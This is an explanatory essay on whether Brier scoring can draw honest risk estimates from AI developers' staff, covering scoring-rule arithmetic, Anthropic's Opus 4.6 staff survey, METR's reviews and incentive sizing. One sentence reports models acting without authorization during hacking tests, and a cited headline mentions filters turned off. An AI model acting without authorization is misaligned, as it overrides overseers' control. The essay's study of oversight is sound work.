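# Can Brier scoring get honest risk estimates from the staff of AI developers?

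## Why does the Brier rule reward an honest probability?

The Brier rule is a method of grading probability forecasts. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for forecasts of rain, and forecasting tournaments on world events now use it too. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who cares only about the penalty does best by stating the probability she believes.

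The risk estimates of AI developers' staff matter because these people test models before release and often know of faults that nobody outside the company has seen. But they may also own shares in the company, want the release to go ahead, or dread being the one who delays it. Whether Brier scoring can get honest estimates from them depends on how well the rule works when people have such motives. To judge that, we first need to understand exactly why it works when they don't.

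### The arithmetic of a single question

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in January 2027, and an outside auditor asks an engineer who has tested it whether the company will withdraw or restrict the model because of a safety problem before 1 July 2027. The answer is yes or no, and it should be clear by July. The auditor is the elicitor, the person or body that asks for the estimate and pays according to its score. The engineer answers with a probability report, a number r between 0 and 1. The probability she actually believes, p, may differ from r, and the auditor cannot see it.

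Let x be 1 if the company withdraws or restricts the model in time and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is then

(r − x)²

and lower is better. The auditor pays a fixed fee minus k times the loss, where k, the score stake, is the money at risk per unit of loss. Let the fee and k both be $1,000. If the engineer reports 0.3 and the company restricts the model, her loss is 0.7² = 0.49 and she takes home $510. If the model stays on sale untouched, her loss is 0.3² = 0.09 and she takes home $910.

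She has to report before she knows x, so what she can weigh is the loss she expects. By her own lights the loss will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p:

expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + pr² + r² − pr². The two pr² terms cancel, which leaves p − 2pr + r². Now add p² and take it away again:

expected loss = (p − p²) + (r² − 2pr + p²) = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

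The term p(1 − p) does not depend on her report r. It reflects her own uncertainty, and is largest, at 0.25, when she thinks the event has a 50% chance, and zero when she is certain. Her report affects only (r − p)², the squared gap between what she says and what she believes, which is zero only when she reports r = p.

For an engineer who believes 0.3, the unavoidable part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Reporting 0.3 adds nothing to it. Reporting 0.1 adds 0.2² = 0.04, and reporting 0 adds 0.3² = 0.09. In money:

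| Report | Pay if the company restricts the model | Pay if it does not | Expected pay at a belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $510 | $910 | $790 |
| 0.1 | $190 | $990 | $750 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $700 |

Flatly denying the risk, as in the bottom row, pays an engineer less on average than reporting honestly. It is tempting because, by her own estimate, it gives her a 70% chance of collecting the full $1,000, more than an honest report can ever pay her, but it pays far less in the other 30% of cases. *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) describes a scoring rule as a menu of payoffs from which the forecaster picks one, and the table shows a small part of such a menu. On this reading, she doesn't need to think in probabilities. She picks the row she likes best, and the elicitor infers her belief from that choice.

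*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains the same arithmetic in a slightly different form. Brier was worried about forecasters who paid more attention to the scoring system than to the weather and ended up "hedging" or "playing the system". His score adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the loss defined above. In his example it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 0.3 every day scores 0.42, and one who says 0.2 every day scores 0.44. Half of 0.42 is 0.21, which is p(1 − p), and half of 0.44 is 0.22, which is p(1 − p) + 0.1². Here p is the frequency of rain in the record rather than anyone's belief, but the algebra is the same.

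The same algebra works when the answer is a quantity rather than yes or no. For example, a forecaster might estimate the number of serious incidents next year and be penalized by the squared error. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proves that the extra expected loss is then the squared distance between the report and the mean of the forecaster's beliefs.

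The auditor has some freedom in how she turns the loss into pay. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that a forecaster's best report stays the same if one multiplies a scoring rule by a positive constant or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. So the auditor can set k and the fee as she likes, and could even pay a different fee for each outcome. She has to be more careful about scoring forecasts relative to a benchmark. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's Brier loss by the loss of a benchmark forecast, such as always stating the frequency of the event, to get a skill score. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that if the benchmark frequency comes from the same set of outcomes, honest reporting is no longer strictly the best strategy, though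 the distortion shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. An auditor with a dozen questions might have too few for the distortion to become small.

### Rules that fail, and other rules that work

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier rule is strictly proper because (r − p)² is zero only when r = p.

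A scoring rule can look reasonable and still lack this property. If the penalty were the distance |r − x| instead of its square, an engineer who believes the probability is 0.3 would expect to lose 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, which is 0.3 + 0.4r. This loss grows with r, so her best report would be 0. If she believed 0.7, her best report would be 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this linear score as their example of an improper rule. It pushes every forecaster to report 0 or 1, so an auditor who used it would learn only which side of 50% each engineer was on.

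A rule that awards one point for being on the right side of 50% fails differently. If an engineer believes the probability of an event is 0.3, she expects any report below 0.5 to have a 70% chance of earning the point. No report does better than the honest one, so the rule is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe of its general form in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. But it is not strictly proper, because reports of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.001 all do equally well. An engineer with even a slight wish to sound reassuring can therefore report 0.001 without lowering her expected score. If an elicitor suspects that her forecasters have such wishes, this rule is about as bad for her as an improper one.

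The main rival to the Brier rule among strictly proper rules is the logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is −log r if the event occurs and −log(1 − r) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the engineer who believes 0.3 expects a loss of about 0.61 if she says so and about 0.76 if she says 0.1. If she says 0, her expected loss is infinite, because she thinks the event could happen and her loss would be infinite if it did. The Brier loss, by contrast, never exceeds 1. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users by the Brier rule and the site Metaculus by the logarithmic one. An elicitor paying real money may prefer the Brier rule because she cannot collect an infinite fine.

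There are infinitely many other proper rules, and they all have one shape underneath. Each corresponds to a convex function, that is, a function whose graph never bends downwards and so never falls below any of its tangent lines. Treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better, and call the function G. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then has

expected score = G(r) + (p − r)G′(r)

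where G′ is the slope of G. The right-hand side is the height, at the point p, of the line that touches the curve at r. Reporting r amounts to choosing that tangent line. Since no tangent rises above the curve, the best she can do is choose the one that touches it at p itself, and she gets that one by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent passes strictly below, and the rule is strictly proper. The Brier rule comes from G(p) = p² − p, and the gap between this curve and the tangent at r is (p − r)², the same penalty as before. The right-side-of-50% rule comes from a V-shaped G made of two straight pieces, and along a straight piece all the tangents are the same line.

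The curve also shows why a proper rule rewards forecasters for gathering information. Suppose the engineer believes the probability is 0.3 and could run one more test, which would raise her belief to 0.7 with probability one third or lower it to 0.1 with probability two thirds. Her unavoidable loss would be 0.21 at a belief of 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.1, for an average of 0.13, compared with 0.21 without the test. At a score stake of $1,000, that reduction of 0.08 makes the test worth $80 to her.

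According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. The computer scientist John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the starting point was how to pay a weatherman so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the theory in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971), and the formula with G is usually named after him, though Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version. Savage also found that for yes-or-no questions Brier's rule is the only proper rule, apart from scale, under which misreporting raises the expected penalty by the same amount when belief and report are swapped. Believing 0.3 and saying 0.1 raises it by 0.04, and so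 does believing 0.1 and saying 0.3. Under the logarithmic rule, the two increases are about 0.15 and 0.12.

### Honest is not the same as right

Everything so far concerns whether the engineer's report matches her belief, which is separate from whether her belief matches the world. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called the match between a forecaster's judgement and her forecast "consistency", and the match between her forecast and what happened "quality". Consistency is the same thing as honesty, and a forecaster can have it and still be badly wrong. Dishonest forecasts can also be right by luck, as when an engineer who is too anxious about a model reports a lower risk than she believes, and the lower figure happens to be correct.

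One part of quality is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts in his paper. Even when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained at most half the time. They may have been reporting what they believed. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale, which is advice for someone who is honest but miscalibrated.

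Calibration alone does not make a forecaster accurate. In Brier's ten-day example, a person who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts were high on some days and low on others, and their loss was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the constant forecast. They did better because they had more discrimination, which is the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier loss combines calibration and discrimination into one number, which is convenient for paying people, but the elicitor cannot tell from a single bad score whether the forecaster was dishonest, badly calibrated, short of information or unlucky.

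For AI developers' staff, the most important distinction is between two ways of arriving at a convenient number. The more familiar is motivated reporting, in which a forecaster states a probability he does not believe. Boutilier (2011) gives an example in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case she will hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to announce a higher chance of rain than he believes. He has an outside stake, which is something to gain or lose from the report or its consequences apart from the score. Boutilier objects that the standard theory assumes such interests away, though they are plainly present in many real uses.

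Now suppose the forecaster has talked himself into expecting heavy rain by giving the worrying charts a little more weight than they deserve. This is motivated belief, the sincere holding of a convenient probability that the evidence does not support. A scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe, which this forecaster already does.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3. One engineer believes 0.3 but reports 0.1 because she wants the release to go ahead. She expects $750 and knows that she is giving up $40. Her colleague honestly believes 0.1, because her hopes for the release have biased her reading of the test results, and reports it. She expects $910. Over many such questions she too will average $750, but she can't learn that from the payment rule on the day she reports. Raising k would give the first engineer a stronger reason to report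 0.3, but it would give her colleague a stronger reason to report 0.1, and perhaps some reason to check her evidence again. The auditor cannot tell from the two reports which engineer is being dishonest.

### What the result assumes

The proof that honesty pays is sound, but it is a proof about a forecaster in rather special circumstances. It needs all of the following:

- No outside stake: the forecaster gains and loses nothing from the report or its consequences except the score, which is hardly true of an engineer with shares in the company.
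- Payments equally valuable whatever happens: a dollar is worth as much to her if the event occurs as if it does not, which fails if the event is a catastrophe.
- Indifference to risk: she cares only about the expected payment, whereas someone who dislikes gambling will lean towards 0.5, the one report for which the Brier rule pays the same either way.
- A forecast that does not affect the event: her estimate leaves the chance of the event as it was, although a high one may well prompt the company to fix the fault.
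- A correct settlement: whoever decides whether the event happened gets it right, even if that is the developer itself.

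## How are AI developers' staff asked about risk now, and what depends on their answers?

The best-documented case of an AI developer asking its staff about risk is a survey of sixteen people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic ran the survey before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It was an ordinary questionnaire, and the company mentions no payment or score for accuracy. But Anthropic relied on the answers more than on any test when it decided which of its safety rules applied to the model.

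### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules under which more capable models need stronger safeguards. It sets action thresholds, levels of estimated risk or capability at which the company must take burdensome measures. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the point at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model did so well on most of these tests that they could no longer show this. The company then had to rely mainly on the staff survey.

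All sixteen were technical staff. In earlier surveys Anthropic had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act and keeps it on task). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job with its existing tools and scaffolding.

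Anthropic then contacted all five who had not answered "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model's abilities lower. It reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

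METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, examined this argument with access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-ups. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) counts the answer options among the serious faults. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, Anthropic could still have correctly written that none of them thought replacement more likely than not. The answers don't show whether the staff's estimates were that high or reassuringly close to 1%.

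Paying by the Brier rule would not have helped, because the rule can only score a number. An elicitor could treat the bottom box as, for example, 25%, but then people whose estimates were 1% and 45% would get the same score whatever happened. METR proposed either adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage. The write-in percentage is clearly better for anyone who hopes to score the answers later.

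METR also raised what it classed as a minor issue with the follow-ups. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries. Even without pressure, the follow-ups could only lower the count, because Anthropic went back only to the people who had said yes. If some people misread a question, some of the noes will be mistakes as well as some of the yeses. Going back to all sixteen, or to the five and a random handful of the others, would have avoided this bias.

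One of the five never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. In the original version of its review, METR treated this as a significant issue because a missing answer had been reported as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

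METR also thought it plausible that the survey's framing nudged people towards understating what the model could do. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and respondents read in its first lines that it was one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing another minor issue and did not object to mentioning the survey's purpose in itself. Still, every respondent who cared about the decision knew which answer favoured which result, so their stake in it could influence what they reported.

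Although the question was poor, it seems to have produced a correct answer. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to full automation of research, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe in this way was very low, but it rejected Anthropic's evidence. On the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. By the spring, however, the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion.

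A yes would also have added little to what Anthropic was already doing or had promised to do. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to meet its ASL-3 security standard, which it already applied to the model, and to write a reasoned report on the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on subjective assessments like this one, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. In the system card, Anthropic described the case for ruling out the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and said it expected models in the near future to cross it. None of this suggests that Anthropic was trying to engineer a reassuring result. A busy team can produce defects like the survey's without any such intention, which is a reason to expect them elsewhere.

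### A speed-up of just under two

By the summer Anthropic was using a different threshold, based on the pace of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition from the version of the policy that took effect in July. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic investigation. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change.

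Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

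METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, and its verdict was split in much the same way as in the spring. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic could fairly write "not yet" in its public statement, because its best estimate was below 2 and it suspected that estimate was too high. But a yes-or-no statement doesn't show how close the figure is to 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff who made the estimate gave a 40% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. A reader who took the statement as a flat no would put that chance at zero. Judged by the staff's beliefs, the reader's expected Brier loss would be 0.4², or 0.16, higher than if the reader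 had said 40%, which is four times the penalty for saying 0.1 when one believes 0.3.

Scoring the staff would not have closed this gap, because it gives their employer no reason to pass on what they report. The staff seem to have put their doubts in writing, but the company left them out when it condensed its findings for the public.

METR published a broader investigation alongside its review, having studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old pace. Brinsa also describes a looser way of surveying staff, informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster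 AI made them at their own work. The October average was about 12 times. METR gave this little weight, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the company's speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic also gave METR some forecasts that are better suited to scoring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. These forecasts are numerical and can be checked once the company trains the model. An elicitor could grade them by squared error, the version of the Brier rule for quantities, without waiting for anything to go wrong.

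However, outsiders can check little for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but gave the company credit for allowing the investigation. Writing about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

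On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its coming share listing to state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to announce that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had judged by how fast it was progressing in general and by what it expected of future models, not by anything it had seen current ones do. The day before that second amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, and had called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

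Under the July wording, an expectation was always enough, so the November announcement was a forecast by insiders, and an unusually consequential one. An elicitor could have asked employees for a probability months earlier, with a question such as "How likely is it that progress over the next twelve months will be at least twice the old rate?" An employee could answer 20% or 70%, and the company's later measurements would show, at least roughly, whether progress had reached that rate.

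### What other developers disclose, and what the law asks for

Most large developers have a document comparable to Anthropic's policy. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the results of early-warning tests go to internal governance bodies. These reviews clearly draw on staff judgement, but neither company states that reviewers give individual probabilities. Outsiders therefore learn, at best, what the group recommended, and not how much its members disagreed.

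In the fullest comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is prepared to accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. If an engineer at such a company reports a 3% chance of disaster, her managers cannot look up whether that is too much, because the company has never decided.

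Stelling and colleagues also looked for people who could challenge a decision from inside the company. Only Anthropic documented a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many developers may therefore have no obvious person to collect risk estimates from staff and pay for them by score, since that job would naturally fall to a risk officer or an auditor. The grades measure what companies have committed to on paper, and their practice could be better or worse.

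METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The exercise examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, not how the companies question their employees.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Because a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments to violate, the Act does little to encourage developers to write down a numerical limit.

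The European Union goes somewhat further. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code, issued in July 2025, calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and to estimate when they expect to develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they have so far. These are in part forecasts, but signatories may express the risk estimates in qualitative terms, which can't be Brier scored. Anthropic already rates risk this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

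No AI developer is known to have graded its staff's risk estimates against what later happened, by the Brier rule or any other. Anthropic does not mention such grading in its account of the sixteen-person survey, and METR did not recommend it. There is little public evidence about other companies, though, and any of them could be doing it privately.

### What an employee stands to gain or lose

Staff risk estimates most immediately affect the release date. An engineer whose estimate helps to push a model over an action threshold may delay work that she and her colleagues have spent months on, while a competitor goes ahead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization during tests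 of hacking ability. An employee at either company therefore has reason to think that bad news can delay a model.

Shares are the easiest stake to value. Anthropic's have traded publicly since November 2026, and Nolan reported in September that OpenAI was preparing an offering at a target valuation of more than $1 trillion. If an engineer holds $500,000 of stock, a 1% fall costs her $5,000. With a score stake of $1,000, her Brier payment can vary by at most $1,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the incentive from shares, because one person's estimate will rarely move the share price by itself. But if she is one of only sixteen respondents, she may think hers could.

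It is also not obvious which answer shareholders would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, telling investors that AI has doubled the pace of research is good news, but the same statement also has consequences under the safety policy. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, reads the 2 November amendment as both supporting the company's claim to a technical lead and warning investors that new safety constraints could affect the pace of its business. An engineer with shares might shade her answer to the factor-of-2 question in either direction, depending on which effect she thought larger.

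The company bears most of the legal risk, but staff feel it through their managers and lawyers. A fine of $1 million is trivial for a firm worth more than a trillion dollars, but claims from investors who believe that a prospectus misled them could be much larger. A written estimate can also be used as evidence. If an engineer puts the chance of harm at 10% and the model then causes it, a court may ask why the company went ahead. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the engineer write "low" or nothing at all.

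Employees also risk their standing at work, which is the hardest of these stakes to measure. Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. But giving an unwelcome probability in a survey is not the same as reporting a breach, and an engineer who expects no retaliation can still fear being thought difficult.

Events in September 2026 suggest that these motives don't always lead insiders to understate the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who were staying at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team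 there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for the means to deliberately slow automated AI research.

Critics also charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour established firms, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). VandeHei and Allen don't dismiss the warnings themselves, having spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The charge is a weak explanation of Coxon's statement, since he had just resigned and accused his employer of acting irresponsibly, but it can't be ruled out for everyone.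 Staff may also have less cynical reasons to give high estimates. A researcher who wants governments to act may feel that 10% will get their attention where 3% would not. One whose friends all work on AI safety may find a high number more comfortable to say aloud than a low one.

None of this shows that Hubinger's figure is dishonest, but "more than 10%" is about as imprecise as the bottom box in the Opus 4.6 survey, since it covers everything from 11% to near certainty. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, some of them describe the risk differently to different audiences, and at least one of those descriptions is not quite what they believe. An elicitor who assumed that insiders always understate the risk, and doubled every figure to compensate, would correct some of their estimates but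 distort others.

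## How large must the score payment be to outweigh a stake in the answer?

The score payment usually has to be far larger than the stake, because the expected penalty for a dishonest report is proportional to the square of the gap between the report and the person's real estimate. If the payment falls by k dollars per point of Brier score, an engineer who shades her estimate by one percentage point gives up k × 0.01² on average, which is 10 cents if k is $1,000 and $10 if k is $100,000. Most outside stakes are worth more than that.

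Brier scoring still gets honest or nearly honest answers if the outside stake is very small compared with k, or if the elicitor can offset it with a payment to the forecaster. An elicitor who knows the stake but cannot offset it can sometimes work out what the forecaster believes from a dishonest report. The amount of money needed depends on whether the stake grows with every percentage point in the reported risk or arrives all at once at a threshold.

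### A cost for every percentage point

Suppose each unit of reported probability costs the forecaster b, so that a report of r costs her b × r. A unit here is the whole distance from 0 to 100%. A dishonest report also lowers her expected Brier payment by k(r − p)², so altogether she gives up

k(r − p)² + br

Raising r slightly changes this sum at the rate 2k(r − p) + b. At her best report the rate is zero, which gives

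r = p − b/(2k)

If the right-hand side is negative, she reports 0.

Suppose an engineer owns $500,000 of company stock and thinks each percentage point of risk she reports will lower the share price by 0.02%. Each point then costs her $100, so b is $10,000. If k is $100,000, b/(2k) is 0.05, and she reports 1% when she believes the risk is 6%. Underreporting costs her $250 in expected score payment and saves her $500 on her shares.

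She would shade by the same five points if she believed 60%, but a report of 55% would mislead hardly anyone. A report of 1% from someone who believes 6% understates the risk by a factor of six. If the elicitor knows b, she can add the five points back without altering the engineer's incentives, since each further point still costs the engineer $100. But the correction fails for beliefs of 5% or lower, because everyone in that range reports 0 and the elicitor cannot tell a belief of 5% from a belief of one in a million.

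If each reported percentage point costs the researcher $100 outside the score, the elicitor needs a k of $500,000 to keep the shading down to one point. With k at the $1,000 used earlier, an outside cost of $1 per point lowers the report by five points. An outside stake can also raise the report. With k at $100,000, a researcher who wants governments to act, values each extra point at $100 and believes the risk is 6% will report 11%.

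### A fixed loss at a threshold

The safety policies of AI developers mostly attach consequences to crossing a threshold, so a stake that takes full effect at the threshold may be the more realistic case. Suppose the engineer loses a fixed sum B if her report reaches the threshold t, and nothing if it stays below. B can be an expected loss. If a blocked release would cost her $200,000 in bonus and shares, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that her answer will decide whether the release is blocked, B is $10,000.

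An engineer whose belief is below t has no reason to lie. One whose belief is above t can report it and lose B, or report just under t and give up k(p − t)² in expected score. She shades if the second cost is smaller, which means if

p − t < √(B/k)

If the stake B is $10,000 and the score payment k is $100,000, √(B/k) is about 0.32. With a threshold of 10%, everyone who believes the risk is between 10% and about 42% reports just under 10%. Someone who believes 40% gives up about $9,000 in score to save $10,000. Someone who believes 45% reports 45%, because reporting just under 10% would cost her over $12,000.

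The elicitor cannot correct these answers by adding a constant, because a report of 9.9% might come from someone who believes 9.9% or from someone who believes 40%. At most, she may notice that nobody reports 20%.

Narrowing the zone to one percentage point requires a k of $10,000 / 0.01², or $100 million. The Brier loss can be as high as 1, so the fixed fee must be at least k to ensure that no forecaster ends up owing the elicitor money. For a survey of sixteen people, like Anthropic's, she would have to set aside $1.6 billion and should expect to pay out most of it.

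| Score stake k | Shading at $100 per percentage point | Width of the shading zone if B is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Every report is 0 | Everyone above the threshold shades |
| $100,000 | 5 points | 32 points |
| $1 million | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| $10 million | 0.05 points | 3 points |
| $100 million | 0.005 points | 1 point |

In both columns, raising the report from 0% to 100% costs the engineer $10,000 in total. But cutting the distortion to a tenth takes ten times as much money in the first column and a hundred times as much in the second.

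Threshold stakes can also produce false alarms. Suppose a researcher gains $10,000 if her report reaches 10%. She would profit from reporting 10% if her true estimate were less than 32 points below the threshold, which covers every estimate under 10%. Even if she were certain that the risk was zero, she would report 10%, giving up $1,000 of her score payment to collect the $10,000.

Boutilier suggests that an elicitor can weaken these incentives by keeping her decision policy secret. If the engineer thought the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, each point she reported would add one percentage point to her chance of losing $10,000, an expected cost of $100. She would then understate the risk by only five points. Hiding the threshold only partly doesn't always help, though. If she knows that it lies somewhere between 5% and 15%, she can avoid the loss by reporting just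 under 5%, which costs her only about $2,250 if she believes the risk is 20%. AI developers also publish many of their thresholds, and keeping them secret would make it harder for outsiders to hold developers to their policies.

Boutilier also observes that a misreport harms the decision only if it changes it, so a cheaper remedy is to make the penalty steep only near the threshold. The elicitor could add a bet to the ordinary Brier payment. Anyone who reports 10% or more would win $900,000 if the event happens and lose $100,000 if it does not. The bet is worth $1 million × (p − 0.1) on average, which is positive only if the person's belief p is above 10%, so the combined rule is still proper. An engineer who believes the risk is 11% now gives up $10,000 by reporting less than 10%, as much as she saves. The bet narrows the zone to one percentage point with $1 million at risk instead of $100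 million. However, few employees would accept a possible loss of $100,000, so the elicitor would have to cover it with a larger fee.

### Paying the stake back

The elicitor can try to cancel the stake instead of outweighing it, using what Boutilier calls a compensation rule. The payment is a proper score, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the resulting decision or plus whatever she loses by it. The payment and the stake together then form a proper rule, so she does best by being honest. Boutilier also proves that no other kind of payment always makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster with a known stake in the decision.

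Suppose the engineer believes the risk is 30%, the threshold is 10%, B is $10,000, and the fee and k are both $100,000. The table compares an honest report with one just under the threshold.

| | Reports 30% | Reports 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier payment | $79,000 | $74,960 |
| Loss from reaching the threshold | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Total without compensation | $69,000 | $74,960 |
| Compensation | $10,000 | $0 |
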